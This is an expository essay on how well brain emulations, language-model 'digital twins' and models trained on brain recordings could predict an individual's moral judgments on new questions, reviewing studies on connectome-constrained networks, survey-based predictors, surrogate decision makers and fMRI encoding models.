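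Some evidence suggests that including more of the biology helps in new conditions. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes artificial networks fitted to brain recordings, including some from mice. Adding some biological features, such as realistic connections between excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved predictions of how the circuit would respond when experimenters disturbed it with light, but adding others did not help. The disturbances were also much simpler than a moral argument.

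### One wiring diagram, many behaviors

Even if the builders include every mechanism that matters, they still have to set its parameters correctly. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modeled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, using 45,669 neurons of 64 types wired according to the connectome. The model had 734 unknown parameters, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds and how strong its synapses are. The team set these by training the network to detect motion in videos, without showing it any recordings from flies. The ten versions that were best at detecting motion agreed with most of the findings of 26 earlier experiments. For example, their combined predictions correctly indicated whether each of 32 types of neuron responds more strongly to brightening or darkening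 light.

The team trained 50 versions of the model, and many differed in their predictions for individual neurons. In living flies, a type of neuron called T4c responds to upward motion. Some versions reproduced this, but in others T4c preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average error on the training task was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of less than 0.4%, so task error alone gave little reason to choose the correct group. Knowing which direction the real T4c responds to was enough to identify that group, which also showed the correct behavior for two other types of neuron that feed into T4c.

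Circuits with different properties can do the same thing, which biologists call degeneracy. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder made the idea well known with models of a small circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two such models with completely different synapses and ion channels (the pores that control a neuron's voltage) that produce the same pattern of firing. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a more recent set of models whose rhythms were all similar, although 7 of the 15 parameters varied over more than 94% of the allowed range. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that real animals also vary, with two- to sixfold differences in many of the properties that matter to the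 circuit.

A toy example shows why this could matter on a new question. Suppose a signal *x* excites a neuron with strength *a* and also inhibits it, by another route, with strength *b*. The neuron's response is:

*r* = (*a* − *b*)*x*

One brain has *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, and another has *a* = 6 and *b* = 5. Both respond with *r* = (*a* − *b*)*x* = *x*, so no test under ordinary conditions can tell them apart. If stress then halves the inhibition *b* in both, the first responds with 1.5*x* and the second with 3.5*x*. Filling gaps in the founder's brain with values from other people can also cause errors. Combining *a* = 2 from the first brain with *b* = 5 from the second gives −3*x*, which reverses the response even though both values came from healthy brains.

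Similarly, Marder reports that crabs cope remarkably well with large changes in their surroundings, but that hidden differences between them appear under extreme conditions. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* describes circuits that normally produce the same rhythm but break down in different ways at extreme temperatures.

A strange moral question would disturb a brain far less than overheating does. It would probably leave most of the founder's neurons within their normal range, where circuits with different properties can behave alike. But the trustees need the founder's own verdict, which is a stricter requirement than a crab's need for a good enough rhythm. If her considerations were nearly balanced, a small error in the emulation could reverse the verdict.

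Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a general theory of how far a connectome determines a network's activity. They use one artificial network, the "teacher", to stand in for the brain. They then train a second network, the "student", to reproduce the teacher's activity. The student has the same connections as the teacher but different settings for its neurons and synapses. They found that the connectome is often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a given task.

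However, according to their abstract for the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), recordings from a small number of neurons can bring the student's activity into line with the teacher's, and the theory can indicate which neurons to record first. Builders emulating a living person might therefore not need to record from every neuron. This doesn't help with the founder, who is dead and whose neural activity can no longer be recorded. The theory also assumes that the student differs from the teacher only in its settings. A model that leaves out neuropeptides lacks a mechanism, and better settings may not make up for it.

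### The learned part of an emulation

An emulation with fitted parameters is partly a learned model, because its builders adjust numbers until its output matches their data, as the builders of a predictor do. Those data come from a limited range of conditions. The connectome greatly reduces how many numbers they have to fit. Lappalainen and colleagues estimate that without it they would have had to fit well over a million rather than 734. This is an advantage over a model that starts with no knowledge of the brain, but 734 numbers still left enough freedom for a simulated neuron to respond most strongly to motion in the wrong direction.

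The emulation also has a tested range. For a single neuron, this includes the firing rates and chemical surroundings in which the builders checked its behavior. For the whole brain, it includes the subjects they discussed with the emulation, the moods they put it in and how long they let it run. The builders can partly check whether the emulation stays within this range as it considers the laboratory's request. If many of its neurons fire at rates that never occurred during testing, the trustees should trust the answer less. This check would not reveal a missing pathway, though, because a pathway that isn't in the model can't show unusual activity.

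The builders of the founder's emulation might use her diaries and letters to set parameters that they can't determine from her preserved brain, keeping whichever settings make the emulation agree with what she wrote. This could improve the emulation, but her writings would no longer be an independent test of it. The emulation would also share a weakness with a predictor trained on the same writings, since several settings might fit everything she wrote but imply different things about her brain tissue.

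### What would distort a moral judgment

No person has been emulated yet, so nobody has measured how these faults would affect an emulated person's moral judgment. But some faults seem likely to change her verdicts while leaving her speech and memories mostly intact.

An emulation can fail by leaving out neuromodulators, which are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how strongly whole groups of neurons respond. Eon Systems points out that flies react differently to the same thing depending on hunger, arousal and recent experience, and that its model largely lacks such internal states. If an emulation of the founder had the brain chemistry of someone who is always calm, it might understand that an animal is in pain without being troubled by it. If her concern for animals depended partly on being troubled, the emulation would judge the laboratory more leniently than she would have.

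Signals from the body could have similar effects. A living brain constantly receives signals about heartbeat, breathing, hunger and pain. Because a preserved brain has no body to supply them, the builders have to invent them or leave them out. If the founder recognized cruelty partly because her stomach turned when she read about cruel experiments, an emulation without that sensation may miss cruelty she would have noticed.

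Plasticity, the way experience changes synapses, matters most for questions that need long study. Without it, an emulation could follow an argument for a short time but could not form lasting memories of it. If the trustees explained the new research one day, they might have to start again the next. They would get the founder's verdict as of the day she died, even if months of reading would have changed her mind. Zanichelli and colleagues require full plasticity, including the growth and loss of connections, before they call a model even a minimal brain emulation. Plasticity is also hard to infer from preserved tissue, because a scan shows a synapse at one moment and not how it would have changed. Even small errors in the rules for changing synapses could make an emulation less like the founder over a long run.

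Another likely distortion would make the emulation more conventional than the founder. Where builders can't measure the strength of a synapse, they will tend to use a value typical of other people. Her distinctive views may depend on many small differences from those values, built up over decades. The emulation might lose some of these differences, and its answers would then move towards what most people of her background would say. The trustees might not notice, because conventional answers sound reasonable. They would learn more from testing the emulation on decisions in her papers that surprised her colleagues, as long as the builders had not used those decisions to tune it.

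## Learned models of individual people: how they are built and how they do on new questions

A predictor can also make a person seem more conventional than she was, because it usually starts from a model of people in general and her papers have to move it away from the typical answer. Researchers have begun to measure how far such data can move a model. They build predictors of living people, often called digital twins, while withholding some of those people's answers, then check how well the predictors reproduce the withheld answers.

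### Three ways to build a predictor

The simplest method leaves the language model unchanged and puts the person's data into its input, before the question. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters of each person's earlier survey answers, then asked it to predict that person's answers to new questions. All the information specific to the person is in that text, and the model relies on its general training for how opinions go together. If the founder's letters mention that she gave up meat at forty, the model has to infer her views on brain tissue from what it learned about other people who gave up meat.

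Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on the person's own writings or choices, as Earp and colleagues propose for patients. The founder might leave a few hundred thousand words, far fewer than the model has already learned from, so much of its behavior would still reflect other people. Builders can also fit a far simpler model to one person. In the kidney-allocation models of Keswani and colleagues, the weights come from the individual, but the researchers choose the list of features, and anything not on the list has no effect on the model's predictions.

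Builders can also train a model on the recorded choices of many people and then adapt it to one person. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes Centaur, a prominent model of this kind. Its makers fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 on ten million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. To make Centaur predict the founder's choices, builders would add her history to its input. The model would learn from the participants' data how people's choices in one situation relate to their choices in another, and the founder would supply only her own data.

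All these methods combine a general expectation with evidence about one person. Peng and colleagues compare this to Bayesian updating, in which the general model supplies an initial guess and the personal data revise it. A simplified description of the result is:

prediction = *m* + *k*(*x* − *m*)

Here *m* is the typical answer, *x* is the person's own answer, and *k* is the share of the difference between them that the predictor captures. Suppose 1 means "clearly wrong" and 7 means "clearly permissible", most people would rate the laboratory's request at 5, and the founder would rate it at 1. If *k* is 0.25, the prediction is 4, which is neutral. If *k* is 0.75, the prediction is 2. If the founder agreed with most people, the prediction would be right for any *k*. Real predictors also make random errors, which the formula leaves out.

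### A floor and a ceiling for accuracy

A predictor can score well by always guessing the typical answer, so the score from that guess serves as a floor. For example, if near misses earn partial credit and people's answers spread evenly along the scale, always guessing the midpoint scores 75%. How closely people match their own earlier answers when retested provides a rough ceiling. The personal data should be judged by how much of the gap between these two scores they close.

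Most of the studies below estimate the typical answer by asking the same language model the question without giving it any personal data. A count of people's actual answers might be more accurate than the model's guess, so the comparison may make the personal data look more useful than they are.

### Predicting answers from the same survey

In an influential early study from 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built predictors of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. They put the transcripts, about 6,500 words each, directly into the model's input. Participants also answered the test questions twice, two weeks apart. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann's summary of the revised results, the predictors' normalized accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, was 83% with the interviews alone and 86% with survey answers added. A model given only demographic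 facts such as age and sex scored 74%, so the personal data seem to have added up to 12 percentage points. On economic games, in which people divide or invest small sums of money, normalized accuracy was only 66%.

Peng and colleagues point out that the data are not public, so other researchers cannot tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Someone who talks for two hours about her church, her job and how she votes may have already answered much of an opinion survey.

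Twin-2K-500, the public dataset of 2,058 Americans described earlier, made it easier to check such claims. It contains 500 questions, and its creators held out 88 of them for testing (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026, *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*). Its first predictors had the 71.7% accuracy cited earlier, compared with a retest agreement of 81.7%. The original test had no floor, not even one based on demographics, so it could not show how much of the 71.7% came from knowing the person.

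Most of the held-out questions came from famous experiments, and descriptions of these are probably in the language models' training data. Peng and colleagues found signs of this when they tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The predictors showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a newly designed version. A high score on a published experiment may therefore reflect exposure to its results in training.

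Personal data helped much more in Kinzinger and Hartmann's study of 500 people in Germany. Each person had answered 949 usable questions in a large household survey. The researchers chose 183 of these questions at random for testing and made the other 766 available to the predictors. One model, Qwen 3, scored 65% to 66% with no personal data and 76.2% with all of it, a gain of 10.8 points. Basic demographic facts alone provided about 4 of those points. The best model reached 78.8%.

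Because the held-out questions were drawn at random from the same survey, many were closely related to questions whose answers the model already had. A person who reports paying off a mortgage, for example, almost certainly owns her home. Many of the held-out questions concerned housing, work, income or migration, and only 3.8%, about seven questions, concerned attitudes, values or personality. The study mostly shows that a model can fill in missing facts about someone's life, which is much easier than predicting a judgment.

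### Moving further from the known answers

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, set a harder test with a long-running panel of Dutch households. They built predictors from answers people gave before 2023 and tested them on answers from 2023 onwards. The two sets of answers also came from different parts of the survey. In the main test, GPT-5.4 exactly matched 47.8% of answers with no personal data, 50.7% with demographic and household facts, and 53.1% when it also had a summary of the person's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers. The best score from any model was 53.6%.

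Peng and colleagues invited people from Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, misinformation and luxury goods. Many of the studies used newly invented material. GPT-4.1 predicted their responses with 74.8% accuracy when given a person's full survey history and 74.6% when given only 14 demographic facts, a difference small enough to be chance. With no personal data, its accuracy was 73.4%. Random answers scored 62.9%.

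| Study | Held-out questions | No personal data | Full personal data | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Random draw from the same survey | 65–66% | 76.2% | No repeat answers |
| Jia and colleagues | Later answers from other parts of the survey | 47.8% | 53.1% | No repeat answers |
| Peng and colleagues | Newly run studies | 73.4% | 74.8% | 81.7% on older tasks |

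The gain from personal data falls from about 11 points to 5 and then to 1 as the questions become less like the known ones. The studies also differed in country, model and scoring rule, so the change in questions may not explain the whole decline. If 81.7% is also a fair ceiling for the new American studies, personal data closed about a sixth of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

Personal data helped somewhat more in predicting how people differ. In the new studies, the correlation between people's actual and predicted answers averaged 0.20 with full histories and 0.15 with demographics. But a correlation of 0.20 means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.20² = 0.04).

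### The pull towards the average

A model can have a low average error without capturing individuals. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 and three small open language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. On openness to experience, which is scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 missed people's real scores by an average of 0.50 points, compared with 0.68 for scores picked at random from the general population's distribution. But two of the small models missed by only 0.47 when they had no posts to read, so beating random scores doesn't show that GPT-4 learned about individuals from their posts.

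Random picks are also a weak baseline. If scores follow a bell curve and the Facebook users resemble the population, always guessing the population's average would reduce the error by a factor of √2, from 0.68 to about 0.48, which is slightly better than GPT-4.

Di Cursi and colleagues then grouped users by their real scores. GPT-4's error on openness was about 0.2 points for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Its low average error depended on users whose scores were close to its usual guess. There were exceptions, such as agreeableness, where the posts helped GPT-4 even with some of the less typical users. The models were also from an older generation, and newer ones might make better use of the posts.

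Tests of newer models show a similar pull toward the middle. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* reports accuracies from 67.8% to 72.0% for several models on Twin-2K-500. In every task, predictions tended to be too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones, as expected from the formula above when *k* is less than 1. Jia and colleagues found that predictors did worst on questions that divided people and on people with unusual patterns of answers. Peng and colleagues found that predicted answers varied less from person to person than real ones for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, predictions made from full histories were closer to the answers the same model gave without any personal data than to the real people's answers.

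Some of this caution is good statistical practice, because a guess near the average has the lowest expected error when the evidence about a person is weak. But the trustees want the founder's judgment mainly for cases where it would differ from other people's. They could remove her papers from the predictor's input and ask about the laboratory again. If the answer stayed the same, her papers had contributed little to it, and it was roughly what the model would predict for anyone.

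A predictor that reproduces a well-known human bias may still fail to predict who has it. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* reanalyzed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, including one on the framing effect, the influence of wording that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers. Changing the description shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the predicted answers by 0.94, so the average effect was roughly right. But among people who read the same description, the correlation between real and predicted answers was 0.003. Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26.

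### Newer models and better use of the data

Most attempts to improve these predictors have produced small gains. Peng and colleagues tried newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, as well as a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. None did better overall than the standard GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached an accuracy of 75.2% and a correlation of 0.23. A summary a tenth as long as the full history worked about as well. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* similarly reports that, in predicting American partisans' views of each other, newer versions of three model families came closer to the average human answers, but in one family the newer version was slightly worse at telling individuals apart.

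Organizing a person's data can make predictions slightly more accurate. Ye and colleagues sorted each person's survey answers into background, ways of making decisions, and values and preferences, then had a model write a profile under these headings. In a test on 100 people, predictions from the profile were about 1.2 percentage points more accurate than predictions from the original answers. Most of the gain came from the profile's section on values and preferences. Telling the model to draw bolder inferences about the person did not reliably help. For the founder, this suggests collecting evidence of what she cared about before trying to reconstruct how she reasoned. However, accuracy improved mostly on questions about shopping, so the gain may not carry over to moral questions.

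The same researchers got a larger improvement on those shopping questions by learning from a group of people first. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, used 20 people's answers about 20 products to learn which parts of a survey history predict whether someone will buy a product at a given price. Their procedure selected two traits, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, and measured them with only seven survey questions. It also produced written rules for when each trait should matter.

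They then tested these rules on 30 other people and 20 other products. With the full survey history, a small version of GPT-5.4 correctly predicted 57.3% of yes-or-no answers in one round and 55.8% in another. With the learned traits and rules, it correctly predicted 62.3% and 62.6%. Random guessing would get 50%, and always guessing the more common answer would get at least that. The people themselves gave the same answer in both rounds 85.0% of the time. The traits and rules improved the predictions, but accuracy was still far below the people's own consistency, even though the test questions differed from the training questions only in the product and price.

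Centaur was a more ambitious attempt to learn from many people. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that it was better than earlier models at predicting participants who weren't in its training data, and that it carried over to new tasks and subject areas. But when Peng and colleagues used it as the base for their predictors, it did worse than GPT-4.1. Possible reasons they suggest include the older language model underneath Centaur, the way they formatted the data, and the differences between the new studies and the experiments it was trained on. Their result doesn't show which of these explanations are right, but it does show that success on new psychology experiments need not carry over to questions about hiring algorithms or the news.

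Centaur's makers have since tested language models on a larger collection of experiments called Psych-201. Kinzinger and Hartmann summarize two of the findings. The further training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant made models' choices less like people's, and giving an assistant a description of a person did not improve its predictions of that individual. Both findings count against the easiest way of building a predictor, which is to give this kind of assistant a description of the person.

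### Moral and end-of-life judgments

The same two baselines apply to moral verdicts. In the uncontroversial kidney comparisons, the typical answer was almost always right, so personal data could add little. In the controversial ones, a model that learned each person's usual choice could be right about 86% to 88% of the time. A test that mixed the two kinds would hide whether a model could reach that accuracy on the controversial comparisons. The models of Keswani and colleagues predict further choices between patients described by the same features, so their task is closer to the German survey test than to the founder's problem.

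Peng and colleagues also tested digital twins on some questions with moral content. The twins were relatively good at ranking people on outcomes related to conflict and helping others. They did worse when one answer was more socially acceptable, and they seemed to choose that answer too often. Their answers showed more trust in others, and more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, than those of the people they represented. A predictor of a founder who cared little about strangers might therefore make her seem kinder than she was, and the trustees could easily believe it was accurate.

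A question about vaccination produced a much larger error. It tests for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine in this scenario, but in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, five models predicted refusal for between 0.2% and 9.4% of participants. If a founder thought that causing harm was worse than allowing it, a model might predict her choices as if that considered principle were a mistake she would not make.

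For medical decisions, a model's predictions can also be compared with those of relatives. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand.

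This figure should also be compared with a simple baseline and with the best accuracy possible. If 75% of patients would refuse a certain treatment, a rule that always predicted refusal would be right more often than the average surrogate, without knowing anything about the patient. Patients also change their minds, so nobody could be right every time. Still, the result suggests that having a lot of information about a person doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. A husband or daughter has usually watched a patient make decisions for decades, and has seen far more than a diary records, yet surrogates were wrong in almost a third of cases.

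The low accuracy of surrogates is a large part of the case for personalized patient preference predictors, such as the fine-tuned language model that Earp and colleagues defend. A predictor would not need to be very accurate to do better than surrogates. But doing better would not show that it had captured the patient's own values, because a model based only on what similar patients tend to want might also do better. A convincing version of the test that Earp and colleagues propose would focus on treatments that patients disagree about, and compare the personalized model with both the patients' relatives and the typical answer. It would also measure how often patients give the same answer when asked again.

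The choice between a personalized predictor and one based on similar patients is also partly a moral one. Suppose both are right 75% of the time. The personalized model might err by misinterpreting a patient's letters, and the general one by treating an unusual patient as typical. A patient who had spent her life disagreeing with her community might accept the first kind of error more readily. The founder's trustees can't choose on accuracy alone either, because they have promised to follow her rather than people like her.

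### New to the model or new to the person

Almost every question in these studies was new to the model but not to the person. The researchers withheld participants' answers about things like privacy and fruit juice, which the participants had years of experience with. The founder's trustees need an answer to a question that was new to her as well. A model could be excellent at recovering opinions people already hold and still be poor at predicting opinions they have yet to form.

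Of the four ways in which a question can be new to a person, these studies come closest to testing new facts. Some of the studies by Peng and colleagues described situations that participants had probably not met before, but answering required no unfamiliar principle or concept. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* also used a survey that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic. For three of the models, the accuracy of predicted answers varied by no more than half a percentage point whether or not they received the date and news of recent events. The models usually recognized the events, so having this information did not improve their predictions.

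The kidney-allocation studies test conflicts between considerations, but only a few that participants had already weighed many times in the same experiment. None of the studies described here tests a conflict the person is facing for the first time, a concept the person has never had, or a view that would take years of study to reach.

The founder's papers might allow a better test. The builders could train a predictor only on what she wrote before 1990, then test it on the first applications of a new kind that she received afterwards, such as the first to involve genetic testing of embryos. Jia and colleagues also split their data by date, but their later questions were ordinary ones. The underlying language model's training data would already reflect how public opinion on embryo testing developed after 1990, so the builders should compare its predictions with and without her papers. They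 would probably find only a few decisions on new kinds of application, but the trustees would learn more from those than from hundreds of questions like the ones she had already answered.

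## Models trained on recordings of brain activity

Builders can also train a network to reproduce a person's brain activity along with her answers. This gives them more to work with than her words alone, but less than the map of her neurons they would need for an emulation. They can only record a living person, so it is too late to use this method for the founder. But suppose another benefactor spends a hundred hours in a brain scanner, reading applications and deciding them, and leaves her trustees both the decisions and the recordings.

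Her scanner would probably use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of which parts of the brain are active. In animals, researchers can record individual neurons instead.

### What internal signals add

If the benefactor decides one application a minute, her trustees get sixty answers an hour. A typical fMRI dataset described below has measurements of 1,000 brain regions every 1.49 seconds, or about 2.4 million numbers an hour. Many of these numbers are nearly redundant because activity is similar in neighboring regions and from one moment to the next, but they still give a model far more to match than sixty answers.

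The usefulness of a recording depends more on what it measures than on how many numbers it contains. In the earlier toy example, two brains with different levels of excitation (*a*) and inhibition (*b*) gave the same response, (*a* − *b*)*x*, until stress halved the inhibition. A recording of the excitatory signal alone would distinguish them, because it would show 2*x* in one brain and 6*x* in the other. The builders could then work out *b* from the response and predict the effect of stress. A recording of only the difference between the two signals would add no information beyond the response. fMRI has some of this weakness, since each measurement pools the activity of a great many neurons over several seconds.

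Engineers use internal signals in a similar way to make AI models that take less computing power to run. In distillation, they train a "student" network to imitate a usually larger "teacher". *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems*, a post on LessWrong, explains that the student can learn from the teacher's internal activity as well as from its outputs. This restricts how the student can arrive at the teacher's answers. But engineers can read every value inside the teacher exactly and give it as many inputs as they like, neither of which is possible with a person.

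In distillation, a student that matches its teacher's internal activity then computes its answers from that activity. Most models of brain activity instead predict the activity as their final step, so no decision depends on it, and the network can arrive at it by steps quite unlike the brain's. The recordings then work like a very long list of extra answers for the network to match. To get the full benefit, the builders of the benefactor's model would have to make the network reach its decisions through the activity it predicts.

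### Copying brains in general or one brain

The essayist Gwern proposed using brain recordings in this way in 2018. In *WBE and DRL*, he credited the idea to an online commentator called starspawn0 and suggested showing the same images to many people, recording each person's brain, and adjusting one starting network until it could quickly learn to match any of them. He thought brain signals might be especially useful for things people find hard to label, such as moral judgments.

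Gwern wanted to capture what brains have in common rather than copy one of them. The benefactor's trustees need to know where she differs from other people, but a network that had already learned what brains share might need less data from her to learn this. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) reports a similar reduction. After training on the fMRI recordings of several people at once, speech models needed only a fifth as much data to predict a new person's brain activity.

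*Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* later proposed building full emulations ("ems"). Its plan is to work out how brain regions connect, build a network with modules connected in the same way, and train it on recordings from electrodes in volunteers' brains. The post says this is probably just emulation. It predicts that the resulting models would share their volunteers' values because they would be "basically copies", though it warns that a damaged copy might lose its empathy. It gives no evidence that matching the recordings would produce a copy.

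As a cheap first experiment, the post suggests distilling one artificial network (the student) from another (the teacher) using only noisy, partial information about the teacher's internal activity. Researchers could then give both networks any new input and see where the student's outputs differed from the teacher's. With a human teacher, they could check the student only on questions the person answered while alive.

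### New kinds of image for a mouse

The best evidence that a model trained on recordings can predict responses to new kinds of input comes from mice. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the activity of about 66,000 neurons in the visual areas of eight mice as the mice watched natural videos. The network had a shared core and smaller parts fitted to each mouse. The team then froze the core and fitted only the smaller parts to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of video for each.

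They tested these models on several types of image absent from their training data, including flashing dots, drifting striped patches and moving noise. They scored each model by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation a perfect model could reach given the noise in the recordings. On the striped patches, the models scored above 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video from a new mouse, whereas models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of video to do as well. Many visual neurons respond most strongly to edges at a certain angle. For the 11% with the strongest such preference in the model, the predicted angle was typically within about 4 degrees of the real one.

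Recordings of activity can also reveal something about the structure that produced them. The network was given no anatomical data, but a simple classifier using its settings for each neuron chose the right cell type out of eleven 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. Wang and colleagues add that a companion study used the same settings to predict which neurons connect to each other, more accurately than the distance between them alone would allow.

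It is less clear how far this success extends. Natural videos are full of edges, spots and movement, so the artificial patterns may have been new combinations of features the network had learned to handle. If so, the nearest equivalent in the benefactor's case would be an application that combined familiar considerations in a new way, not one that required a new concept. The model also covers only part of the visual system, in mice that were passively watching a screen.

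### New films and new game levels

Tests on people have produced weaker results. The Algonauts 2025 challenge asked teams to predict the fMRI responses of four people watching films and television programs. *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (Scotti and Tripathy, 2025) reports that the teams had 65 hours of training recordings per person, about 55 of them from the sitcom *Friends*. The teams first tested their models on a season of *Friends* that was not in the training recordings, then competed on six films and programs chosen to be unlike the training material.

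d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, describe the winning model. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.32 with the recorded activity for the new season of *Friends* and 0.21 for the unlike material. It scored 0.26 on *Pulp Fiction*, 0.19 on a nature documentary and 0.17 on a silent Charlie Chaplin film. So it lost about a third of its score on average, and nearly half on the Chaplin film. Some of this loss may not be the model's fault, because a silent film gives the hearing areas of the brain little to respond to, and even a perfect model might then score lower. The team estimated the best possible score only from two films that were part of the training material. By that standard, the model reached a normalized correlation of 0.54. They describe this as capturing 54% of the explainable variance, but variance goes with the square of a correlation, so the figure should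 be nearer 30%.

The challenge provided little evidence about which kind of network is most like a brain. Scotti and Tripathy note that the leading entries had very different designs and almost the same scores. Their own team's entry, which used only simple linear operations, came fourth with a score of 0.209. The winner, which averaged the predictions of 1,000 networks, scored 0.215. All the top teams also relied on existing AI models to process the films' images, sounds and words. From the brain recordings, their networks mostly learned to predict brain activity from those models' output. The recordings had much less effect on how the networks interpreted a film.

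TRIBE v2, a larger version of the winning model, tends towards the average, as predictors of people's answers also do. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, trained it on recordings from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. Without any data from the new people, it predicted a group's average response better than most members' own recordings did, partly because averaging removes noise. However, a group average is not what the benefactor's trustees need. Training the model on up to an hour of recordings from each person improved its predictions for that person.

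The 2026 paper also acknowledges that the model treats the brain as a passive observer and does not produce behavior. A version trained on the benefactor could predict her brain's responses as she read an application, but it would not give her trustees a decision.

People make decisions when they play video games, but predictions of their brain activity during play carried over even less well to new material. In *Brittle Brain Encoding*, Harel, Paugam and colleagues (2025) scanned five people for a total of 84 hours as they played *Super Mario Bros.* They tried to predict brain activity from a network trained to play the game, an untrained network of the same design, and the contents of the game console's memory. On levels included in the training data, each of the three explained about 30% of the variation in the best-predicted brain areas. All three did far worse on two new levels of the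 same game, and the drop was generally larger than any difference between them.

Harel and colleagues expected this failure because they didn't think that a game console works like a brain. They used brain data to train only the last step, from each network's activity to the scans. The study therefore doesn't show that a network trained throughout on recordings would fail in the same way. But a console's memory scored well on familiar material, which shows how little such a score can mean.

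### Equal scores, different insides

A model can predict brain activity well for the wrong reason. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) describes language models trained only on written text that could still predict activity in brain areas that process the sounds of speech. The models encoded word length, and words with more letters tend to have more sounds. When her team removed the length information, the models could no longer predict this activity. Such a model should go wrong on a word like "though", which has six letters but only two sounds. Toneva's group caught the mistake because they already knew a good deal about the brain's hearing areas, but nobody knows as much about how a brain weighs a promise against a patient's safety.

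Models trained on the same recordings can also differ in their internal activity, even when they make similarly accurate predictions. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight network designs on recordings from the visual cortex of three freely moving mice. Two of the designs predicted new activity almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. The researchers then tested how well a simple classifier could use each network's internal activity to identify which of eight angles a striped pattern had. The classifier was right 78% of the time with the first design and 61% with the second. Designs that predicted brain activity better usually did better on this test too, but prediction scores alone didn't show what the networks had learned.

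*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from comparing fMRI recordings of ten people with 47 existing vision models, which had been trained on images and videos rather than brain data. Several very different models matched a given brain region about equally well by the usual measures. The researchers then looked at how each region's activity relates to activity in the other regions, a pattern that is much the same from one person to the next. The same models differed sharply on this test, and none reproduced the pattern as well as another person's brain did.

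A model may even lack some of the best-known features of the brain it predicts. Each side of the visual cortex responds to the opposite half of what a person sees. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) tested TRIBE v2 with flickering patterns on one side of the screen, and the model's predictions showed no such effect. The likely cause is that the model averages its information about each video over the whole frame before predicting anything, which removes information about where things are. The model also lacked the map of high and low tones found in the hearing areas, and nothing in its design obviously explains why. Yet it located the brain's main motion area very precisely. If the benefactor's trustees had a model with a gap like this, its average score on familiar material might not reveal the gap.

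### Scans of people judging right and wrong

A small group of alignment researchers has used brain scans to try to improve the moral judgment of language models. They used public fMRI data from people who had read short accounts of moral, immoral and neutral acts and rated each one from 1 to 4. They trained four language models, all small by current standards, to predict the scans from the text. They also trained the models on ETHICS, a set of questions about whether acts are acceptable by common-sense standards, and compared them with models trained on ETHICS alone.

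Adding the scans did not consistently improve the models' answers. One model gained 2.5 percentage points on the standard questions and 1 on a harder set, but both gains were within the margin of error. The training also did not make the models significantly better at predicting brain activity, so they had probably learned little from the scans. This makes the experiment weak evidence against the whole approach, as the group says. The scans were also coarse, with each reduced to 1,024 numbers.

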